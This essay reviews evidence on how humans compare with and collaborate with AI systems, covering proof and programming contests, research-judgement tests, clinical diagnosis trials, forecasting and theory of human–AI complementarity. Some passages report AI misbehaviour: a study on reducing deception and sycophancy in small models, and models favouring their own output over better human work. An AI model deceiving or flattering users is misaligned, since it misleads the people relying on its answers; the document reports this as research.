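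The referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with negative scores for wrong proofs, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a wrong proof. The pass mark was an average of 0.5. ProofCouncil passed nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra passed seven on its own. Of the other three entries, MerLean passed four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 this time and GPT-6 Astra $36. The one problem ProofCouncil failed was about geodesics, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 on it.

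A harness does not always improve a model's results. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's two base models, yet MerLean passed three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, so the best systems' results are weak evidence of what a mathematician could do with a free model.

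The rise from six passes to nine is not a reliable measure of the rate of progress, because both the problems and the scoring changed between rounds. For this reason, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, advises against pooling the rounds. Better models probably account for much of the rise, since newer models also solved problems 8 and 10 after the earlier failures. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

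Writing and attribution improved less. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and they gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative scores for exposition. Mathematicians usually do better in published papers, but the test included no blind grading of the human solutions for comparison.

### Ten hours of programming

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had earlier helped to build OpenAI Five, won the heuristic programming contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2025. An OpenAI system competed at the same time and came second, ahead of the other finalists. Contestants had ten hours to write a program for one optimisation problem that was too large to solve exactly, and a computer scored the programs by the quality of their answers. Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher than the OpenAI system's.

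Dębiak's win is better evidence of a human lead than First Proof's June result in one respect, because he had no head start. But the final had only one problem, which might have suited him, so we can't estimate from it how often he would have won on other problems.

Humans soon lost their lead in shorter contests. In December 2025 ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won one of AtCoder's regular four-hour heuristic contests against hundreds of people. The field was weaker and the contest shorter than at the ten-hour finals, so the win does not prove that ALE-Agent would have beaten Dębiak there.

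### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Research has fewer clear scores than programming, and results depend heavily on which part of the work a test measures. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the choice of experiments. They gave eight open-ended AI research problems to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and compared it with 24 recruited experts. A fixed coding agent ran the model's experiments, so the score depended on which experiments the model chose and what it concluded from them.

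Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, a demanding comparison because the best attempt could come from a different expert each time. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have needed a little under four months to build a 2.3-fold lead, so they would have matched the best experts around the middle of 2026.

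AI systems also did better at finding methods for well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten behaviours were measurable, which suits a system that can try many methods and keep the one that scores best.

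People did better than models at judging research that nobody had done yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guesses would usually agree with the experts on 40% to 60% of the pairs, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

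Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance and one scored below it (Wang 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The human lead on this task therefore lasted through at least one generation of models that had improved greatly at mathematics.

Models also fell short on whole pieces of work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

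Most of the models' mistakes were errors of judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Does a known answer favour people?

First Proof's human score is ten out of ten by design, because mathematicians submitted only problems they had already solved, leaving out any they had tried and failed to solve. The mathematicians had no 24-hour limit, and none had to work outside their own field. A single mathematician facing all ten June problems under the machines' rules would probably have done much worse than ProofCouncil.

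The selection process also favoured people. Before the June round, the problems' authors tested several public models on them, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a reference that nearly settled it. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems. This screening was reasonable for a test of originality, but it means the systems' failure rate does not apply to research problems in general.

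In another respect, a known answer helps the machine. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos note in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that every problem in the first round already had an unpublished proof of five to seven pages. Systems could therefore rely on a short proof existing. Some of the June problems also stated what to prove, which kept systems from pursuing a false answer. Sucharit Sarkar and his colleagues had no such help with problem 7, and spent two or three hours trying to prove something false before they found a counterexample.

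Problem 3 asks for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds, and the human solution answers this only in part. It proves the inequality for probabilities up to 10^−46 by connecting the question to a famous conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but it proved the inequality for two infinite families of probabilities, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and found counterexamples for most values above 1/3. The human solution used a deeper idea but did not include these results. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer.

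Humans have no head start on open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five. One of the extra proofs took 41 hours and cost $617.

People had solved none of the 68 problems, so the 3% success rate doesn't show a human advantage, even though it is far below seven out of ten. Thomas Bloom had also picked the problems from 652 open Erdős problems partly for their difficulty. The 372 problems in OpenAI's October release have the opposite bias to First Proof's, because the AI system has all the answers and people have none. Leech and colleagues add that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. A fair test in the other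 direction would give mathematicians problems that an AI system had solved privately, with the same time limit that the AI systems had.

*TASTE* favours humans because it treats the experts' choice as correct, so a model that recognised a good proposal before the experts did would lose points. Following up the proposals to see which ones worked would be a better test, though it could take years. Epoch's standard also comes from people, but graders can check whether an analysis contains a mistake or omits its main finding, so its result is harder to attribute to the scoring.

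### Novelty, judgement and feedback

Novelty explains part of the human lead in mathematics. The June systems did best when a problem resembled published work, and their clearest failure was Guth's missing idea. Terence Tao, who worked on both UCLA systems, made a related point in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026). He compared human experts to mountain climbers who scout the terrain patiently, whereas AI models jump. Ansatz's shared memory was an attempt to help models work more patiently, and its success on problem 4 suggests that patience was at least part of what the June systems had lacked.

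Novelty alone cannot explain the pattern, because models can do well in unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The median person is not an expert, but this result would be surprising if new situations were the model's main weakness.

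Access to feedback seems to explain the results better. A game responds to every action, an experiment returns a measurement, and AtCoder's scoring program ranks every answer. Models have matched or passed people on many such tasks. They get no comparable feedback on whether a research proposal is promising or whether a report makes its main finding prominent enough. Proofs fall in between because they are either right or wrong, but a system without a formal checker has to judge that itself. First Proof's referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in careful detail but were vague about the hardest ones.

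This is a guess from a handful of tests that differ in many other ways. If it is right, models will improve faster on tasks that can be scored well automatically, and people will keep an advantage longer in judging work that has no such score. People still do that job in mathematics. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's editors, on how hard the June solutions were to check.

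None of these mathematical tests covers the choice of what to prove. Williams told Johnson that finding fruitful questions is a large part of a mathematician's job, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that current models lack a broader agenda. Both may be right, but Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. The case for a human lead in this kind of work rests on mathematicians' opinions rather than test scores.

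## Experiments on people working with AI

In the head-to-head tests, people worked separately from the AI systems, so those tests could not show what happens when a person works with a system that is already better than they are. Hundreds of experiments have studied this, mostly using everyday judgements such as spotting a fake review or diagnosing a patient. Unlike case reports, these experiments count every answer people give, good or bad, so they can measure the average effect of adding a person.

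### Three scores on the same items

To measure synergy, researchers score people alone, the AI alone and the two as a team on the same items. They usually assign people at random to work with or without the AI. Some instead have each person answer alone, see the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. That design records which answers people changed, but some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question again.

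The AI-alone arm needs careful design too. If the researchers write a good prompt for the AI but give the participants an empty chat window, the two arms differ in the prompt as well as in whether a person is involved. In medical experiments, the AI usually receives a tidy written case prepared by a doctor, so it works alone only after the doctor has done that preparation.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

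Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the experiments they could find from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three scores. There were 106, with 370 separate comparisons. For each comparison they computed

g = J × (team's average − better solo average) / standard deviation

The difference in brackets is synergy as defined earlier. Dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary, puts results from different kinds of task on one scale. J corrects for small samples and is slightly below 1. If a team averages 69%, the AI averages 73% and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about −0.4.

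| Comparisons | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference between cases where the human was stronger and cases where the AI was stronger is much clearer, and the bottom row is the relevant one for strong AI systems.

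One study tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and with the AI 69%, which was less than the AI alone. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

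The overall loss seems to persist with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier work, found a larger average loss of 0.35 across 54 experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank to 0.20, so there is fairly good evidence of a loss, though how large it is remains uncertain.

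### Doctors with and without a model

Medicine has some of the best experiments, because the participants are professionals and several trials compare people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know each answer's source scored the full reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

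GPT-4 by itself scored higher than the doctors, but using it hardly helped them. Inexperience may partly explain this, since 16 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group used such models less than once a month, if at all. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 by itself, whereas the doctors wrote their own. The scoring rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a model may produce more easily than a doctor with limited time. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through the cases, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

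Some of the same researchers then tested whether a better way of working with AI would help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used the same cases with a customised GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a comparison that listed their disagreements and criticised both assessments. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors went first, compared with 75% without the AI. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on the calculation, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

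So a better process closed most of the gap, but the doctors still did not outperform the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the AI-alone score came from 30 responses, too few to detect a small synergy. The AI was also less independent than the researchers had intended. When the doctor went first, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers checked, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answer.

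The gap was larger in a kidney medicine trial that used a stronger model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as correct if the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one. In the table below, the figure for the skin-disease AI alone is calculated from the skin-disease study's published counts.

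| Trial | AI | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, ordinary chat | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General medicine, structured process | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Skin disease | Llama 4 Scout with medical texts | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Reviews of the wider medical literature have found similar results. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that doctors with a model did not consistently beat the model alone in three-arm studies. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that teams rarely did better than both the human and the AI working alone. For treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that doctors scored higher with GPT-4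 than without it, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A person with a better adviser can lose points by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting right advice (under-reliance). The skin-disease study provides enough data to count both errors in full. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the choice made by CORA, an AI system that cites medical texts, and could change their own. The following table shows their first answers, inferred from the published counts.

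| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

CORA alone was right on 473 + 171 = 644 of the 736 answers. Someone who always knew whom to believe would have been right on 692, or 94%, so there was plenty of complementarity. The doctors finished with 608. They rejected CORA's advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected them, and they kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. They also somehow changed six answers on which both had been right. Compared with always accepting CORA's answer, that makes

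644 − 61 + 31 − 6 = 608

Doctors therefore missed 61 right answers by relying on CORA too little, and lost 17 by giving up their own right answers for its wrong ones. The imbalance was even greater in the kidney trial: doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they had got wrong and GPT-5 had got right, but changed just one answer from right to wrong after a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that people's ability to recognise a correct suggestion may limit the team more than the model's accuracy does.

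Doctors in the skin-disease study had some idea of when to trust CORA. They rated whether its sources supported its answer, and they accepted correct advice 77% of the time when they saw support and 34% when they saw none. But apparent support also made wrong advice more persuasive. Doctors who already had the correct answer kept it despite wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. Those numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources experimentally.

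If the doctors had accepted CORA's answer whenever they saw support for it in a source, and otherwise kept their own, they would have scored 619 on these questions, better than the doctors' 608 but worse than CORA's 644. Even where the doctors saw no support, only CORA was right in 50 cases and only the doctor was right in 25. To improve on CORA, the doctors would have needed to identify a group of disagreements in which they were right more often than CORA, and their judgement of the sources was not good enough for that.

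Other studies have tested over-reliance by deliberately giving people bad advice. *From model failure to system harm* describes an experiment in which a systematically biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another, in which wrong advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below the unaided level. These results show that people are easy to mislead, but they are weaker evidence about teams with a strong system, which gives bad advice much less often.

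### Forecasting world events

Forecasts can be combined by arithmetic, so nobody has to decide whom to trust on each question. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

*ForecastGym*, a benchmark from November 2026, combined the average forecast of four AI models with the price on a prediction market, where traders bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of an event's probability.

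| Forecaster | Brier score, last forecast |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

Mixing the market's human forecast with the models' forecasts beat the best model by a wide margin, but only because the market was so much better than the models. The mixture was no better than the market alone. Giving the models an even smaller weight would not have helped, since the scores in the table imply that any weight on them made the forecast slightly worse.

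Mixtures of AI and market forecasts had done better a year earlier. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on two sets of questions. On the easier set, the system beat the market, and adding the market price did not improve its forecasts. On a harder set from heavily traded markets, the market did slightly better than the system, but a mixture with about a third of the weight on the AI beat both, which is synergy between a crowd and a machine. This synergy may have been absent from the newer benchmark because the models and questions were different, or because traders now consult AI models themselves, in which case the market price is no longer a purely human forecast and already includes much of what the models know.

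A single expert adds less than a market, which pools the judgement of many people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in predicting how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the results, but the model alone did better. This was despite the researchers picking the best expert after seeing the scores, which favours the human side. They leave open whether people and models could do better by discussing a question before forecasting.

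### Attempts to make teams work better

Neither of the most obvious remedies, showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, made a significant difference to synergy in the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations also did not significantly protect the 457 clinicians from the biased AI, and the skin-disease study suggests that plausible sources can make wrong advice harder to resist.

Explanations may work better when people later learn the correct answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 gave participants this feedback. Average synergy was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 with both, though the uncertainty range for the second figure ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback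 experimentally, so the difference could come from something else about those ten. The lack of feedback is still a fair criticism of the field, because people need to see results to learn when to trust an adviser.

The evidence on training is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken an AI literacy course. By contrast, Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which trained doctors scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without it. That is a large improvement, but the comparison does not include the model alone.

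It also matters when doctors see the AI's output. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* found larger benefits when doctors saw the case and the AI's output together than when they reached their own decision first. In the structured trial with GPT-4, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both approaches probably work mainly by getting doctors to follow the AI more often. That helps when the AI is better than the doctor, but a doctor who always followed it would only match it.

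Splitting the work could in principle do more, because people and AI would each handle only what they do best. By 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 could have been due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* has more data and found significantly better synergy when people and AI divided the work to some extent. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so this finding needs to be tested in a proper experiment. A good split also requires knowing which parts people still do better, and there are fewer of those parts when the AI is stronger.

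### How far the averages apply

Researchers tend to choose tasks with known answers and participants who are easy to recruit. About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis involved choosing from a fixed set of options. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice. Many participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, and *AutoAnalysis* found that they gained less from AI than other participants. An AI that beats crowdworkers at spotting fake reviews may not be strong compared with the best people, so even the bottom row of the 2024 table includes many fairly weak systems.

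The AI systems also go out of date before the results appear. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which lengthens the delay. CORA ran on an open model that a clinic could install itself, while a version with GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger set of similar questions. A better model leaves fewer errors for a doctor to correct, so synergy would probably be harder to achieve if these trials were repeated with current systems. But doctors have had much more practice with AI since 2023.

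Trials in real clinics are closer to ordinary work but often don't test the AI alone. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial compared this with two radiologists reading each scan, so it does not measure what the remaining radiologists added to the AI. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports better decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes.

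### Rare corrections within a negative average

A person can lower a team's average score and still make important corrections. The doctors in the skin-disease study did worse than CORA overall, but they resisted its wrong advice 31 times. Whether those 31 cases outweigh the 67 answers lost elsewhere depends on how much each mistake would have harmed the patient, and a percentage score counts all mistakes equally.

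Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and misses 20 tumours. A radiologist checks its work, finds 5 of the missed tumours and wrongly sends 60 healthy people for further tests. The team makes 55 more mistakes than the AI alone. But if a missed tumour does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, the radiologist has prevented 250 units of harm and caused 60. Vaccaro and colleagues made this argument in 2024 for keeping people involved where rare errors do great harm. It holds only if people catch those errors, and a study has to measure directly whether they do.

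Most experiments are too small to reliably detect rare but important human corrections. If a person makes one in every 1,000 decisions, a study with 736 decisions has only about an even chance of containing one. An average over participants can also hide a few people who consistently improve on the AI, especially if each person answers only 16 questions.

Participants in the experiments also can't choose their problems, as people could in the mathematics and Go cases. They have to give a final answer on every item, including those where the AI is almost certainly right. Gerbicz could ignore AlphaEvolve's other results and work on the one he knew how to improve, and an amateur who understands rings could avoid challenging KataGo for nearly the whole game. An experiment that let people overrule the AI only a few times, on items they chose, would come closer to those conditions.

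## Theory and simulation of when a weaker partner helps a stronger one

Even someone who rarely overrules a strong AI has to be very good at choosing when to do it. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a person on 70, and the person is right on 3 of the AI's 5 errors. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 98. But the two disagree on 31 questions, and the AI is right on 28 of those.

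A chooser who corrects all 3 errors but also wrongly overrides the AI 4 times scores 95 + 3 − 4 = 94, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI alone, the chooser can make at most 2 wrong overrides in those 28 cases. A chooser who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score 82.5 on average.

A more accurate AI leaves less room for error in choosing between its answers and the person's. Suppose the AI is right on 990 of 1,000 questions, the person is right on 700, and the person is still right on 60% of the questions the AI gets wrong. The person can then correct 6 errors, but only the AI is right on 296 questions. Even if the chooser catches all 6 errors, wrongly overriding the AI on about 2% of the 296 cancels the gain, compared with about 11% of the 28 in the previous example.

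A weaker partner can help a stronger one only if the two make different errors and whoever chooses between their answers has some way to tell which is right. Theorists have tried to work out how different the errors must be and what the chooser needs to know.

### Uneven errors

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, sort cases into types. The person and the algorithm each have an average error on each type, and the team's error on that type depends only on those two errors and lies between them. Under these assumptions, the team cannot beat an algorithm that is at least as good as the person on every type, but it may beat one that is better only on average.

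In an invented example, doctors grade the severity of a disease. The patients are split evenly between two types, and the weight is how far the team leans towards the doctor.

| Patients | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even errors, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 25% | 0.51 |
| Fairly even errors, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.53 |
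| Uneven errors, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Uneven errors, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The averages for the doctor and the algorithm are the same in both halves of the table, and so are the weights. The team beats the algorithm only in the lower half, where each member is much better than the other on one type. Their general condition rearranges to

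synergy = Cov(w, a − h) − average w × (H − A)

Here w is the weight on the person, a and h are the algorithm's and the person's errors on each type, and A and H are their averages, with the algorithm better on average. The covariance is large when the team gives the person weight mainly on the types where the person is better. The other term is the loss from giving weight to someone who is worse on average. In the table, synergy is 0.100 − 0.125 = −0.025 in the upper half and 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.05 in the lower. When the AI is much stronger, H − A is large, so the team gains only if it gives the person weight rarely and on the types where the person is better.

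Donahue and colleagues prove that a team that beats both its members overall cannot improve on the person alone for every type of case. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type, and then the team could not beat both. By the same argument, the team cannot improve on the algorithm alone for every type. In the lower half of the table, for example, type 2 patients would be better off with the doctor alone (0.35) than with the team (0.46).

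A team can outperform both the person and the algorithm even when they find the same cases hard. In another of the paper's examples, the doctor and the algorithm both do worse on type 1, but the doctor's error varies so much more than the algorithm's that the team still beats either one alone.

### Correlated errors and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived how much an ideal combination of two judgements can gain. Let h and m measure how strongly the person's and the machine's evidence favours the right answer, relative to random noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. If the noise is equally large for both, the strength of the combined evidence is

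√((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

Take a machine with strength 2 and a person with strength 1. If their errors are unrelated, the combination has strength 2.24. If the correlation is 0.5, it has strength 2, so the person adds nothing. (With a still higher correlation the person becomes useful again, because an ideal combiner could use the person's errors to cancel the machine's, but real teams are unlikely to manage this.)

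The researchers tested the model on 4,800 distorted pictures, which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted into 16 categories. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two machines. The lower correlation favours mixed pairs, but a mixed pair beat both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate.

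Beating a pair of machines is a stricter test for a human-machine pair than beating one machine. It is also a useful test, because anyone who can add a person to an AI system can usually add another AI system instead. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs and 0.71 for two machines in their predictions. With those values, the formula implies that the person's evidence must be at least 72% as strong as the machine's for the person to be as good a partner as a second machine.

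Confidence ratings helped to settle disagreements. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's as well raised it to 72.2%. Also adding a record of which categories each partner tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%. The model had been trained to use this information on pictures with known answers, whereas a person working with an unfamiliar AI system has had no such training.

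### Why confidence alone guarantees nothing

Without such experience, a team can do worse than its least accurate member even when every member's confidence is calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or no. Calibrated means that when a member says 60%, the answer is yes 60% of the time. The paper proves that any rule that never does worse than the least accurate member, whatever the questions, must in effect always follow the same member. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote or following the most confident member can therefore each do worse than the least accurate member on some sets of questions.

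Their proof builds sets of questions on which a given rule fails. The following small set, built in the same way, defeats the rule of following whoever is more confident:

| Number of questions | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | No |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | No |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | No |
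| 12 | 20% | 0% | No |

Both members are calibrated. For example, the person says 60% five times, and the answer is yes three times. Alone, each gets 5 of the 34 questions wrong. On the six questions where one says 60% and the other 20%, the rule follows the 20% because it is further from 50%, and it is wrong every time. The team therefore makes 6 errors, one more than either member alone. Averaging the probabilities also gives the wrong answer on these six questions.

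Someone who had seen the answers to enough similar questions would notice that a combination of 60% and 20% always means yes, and would get all 34 right. Synergy is therefore still possible under the theorem, but the members' separate probabilities cannot guarantee it. Peng and colleagues show that the problem can be avoided either by knowing that the members err independently or by learning from past cases how their answers go together. The possibility of such learning is a good reason to give people feedback in experiments, as critics of that literature have urged.

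The theorem also has one exception. A rule can safely follow the first member by default and switch to the second only when that member is completely certain, because a calibrated member who says 100% is never wrong. For example, an amateur could leave every Go move to KataGo except when a ring of stones is plainly about to be captured. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the person may be right much less often in the cases where the AI disagrees.

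The result covers only questions with two answers, scored as right or wrong. For forecasts scored by squared error, averaging never does worse than the weaker member, but when one member is a strong AI, the average can still do worse than the AI alone.

### Shared information

People also make predictable mistakes when they combine advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's view as independent even though both rely partly on the same evidence. A doctor might read a test result, see that the AI agrees, and become more confident without realising that the AI read the same result.

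In their model, the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. A person who allows for it correctly always adds something, provided they know something the AI does not. A person who counts the shared evidence twice makes the result worse than the AI's alone once the AI is strong enough, and how strong depends on the overlap. Strength here means precision, which is one divided by the variance of the errors. If the person's own information is as precise as what was known beforehand, then by their formula the AI alone overtakes the team once it is 5.7 times as precise as the person at 10% overlap, 2.6 times at 25%, and 1.5 times at 45%. Above 75% overlap, the team never beats both members.

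Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone must eventually perform best unless people get better at using it. This conclusion depends on the overlap staying roughly constant as AI improves, which they argue will happen as long as AI systems draw on the same kinds of sources. New sensors or access to private records could change the overlap.

A different difficulty is not knowing how good the partner is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy is uncertain. It is enough that the AI's predictions are known to have some minimum connection with the truth and that the two do not tend to err in the same direction. If they do, a guaranteed gain requires

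shared error < AI's minimum connection with the truth × share of the person's estimate that is noise

Shared error and connection with the truth are both covariances. The baseline here is the person alone, so the result is about augmentation. The mathematics is symmetrical, though, so swapping the roles covers a strong AI with a human adviser of uncertain quality. The last term then becomes the share of the AI's estimate that is noise. This share is close to zero for a very accurate AI, so even slightly shared errors remove the guarantee.

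Byun and Wilder measured how closely the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini correlated with people's errors. The correlation was 0.216 for predicting the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 for forecasting world events. The second figure looks suspicious because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% every time would give. Asking the models to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlation for the social science experiments from 0.216 to −0.338, but the combined predictions improved only slightly.

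### Answers that neither would give alone

A team can sometimes do better than a perfect chooser. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team can settle on an answer that neither member proposed, a possibility that models of a chooser leave out. Amin and colleagues give a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%, which justifies treatment that either alone would have advised against.

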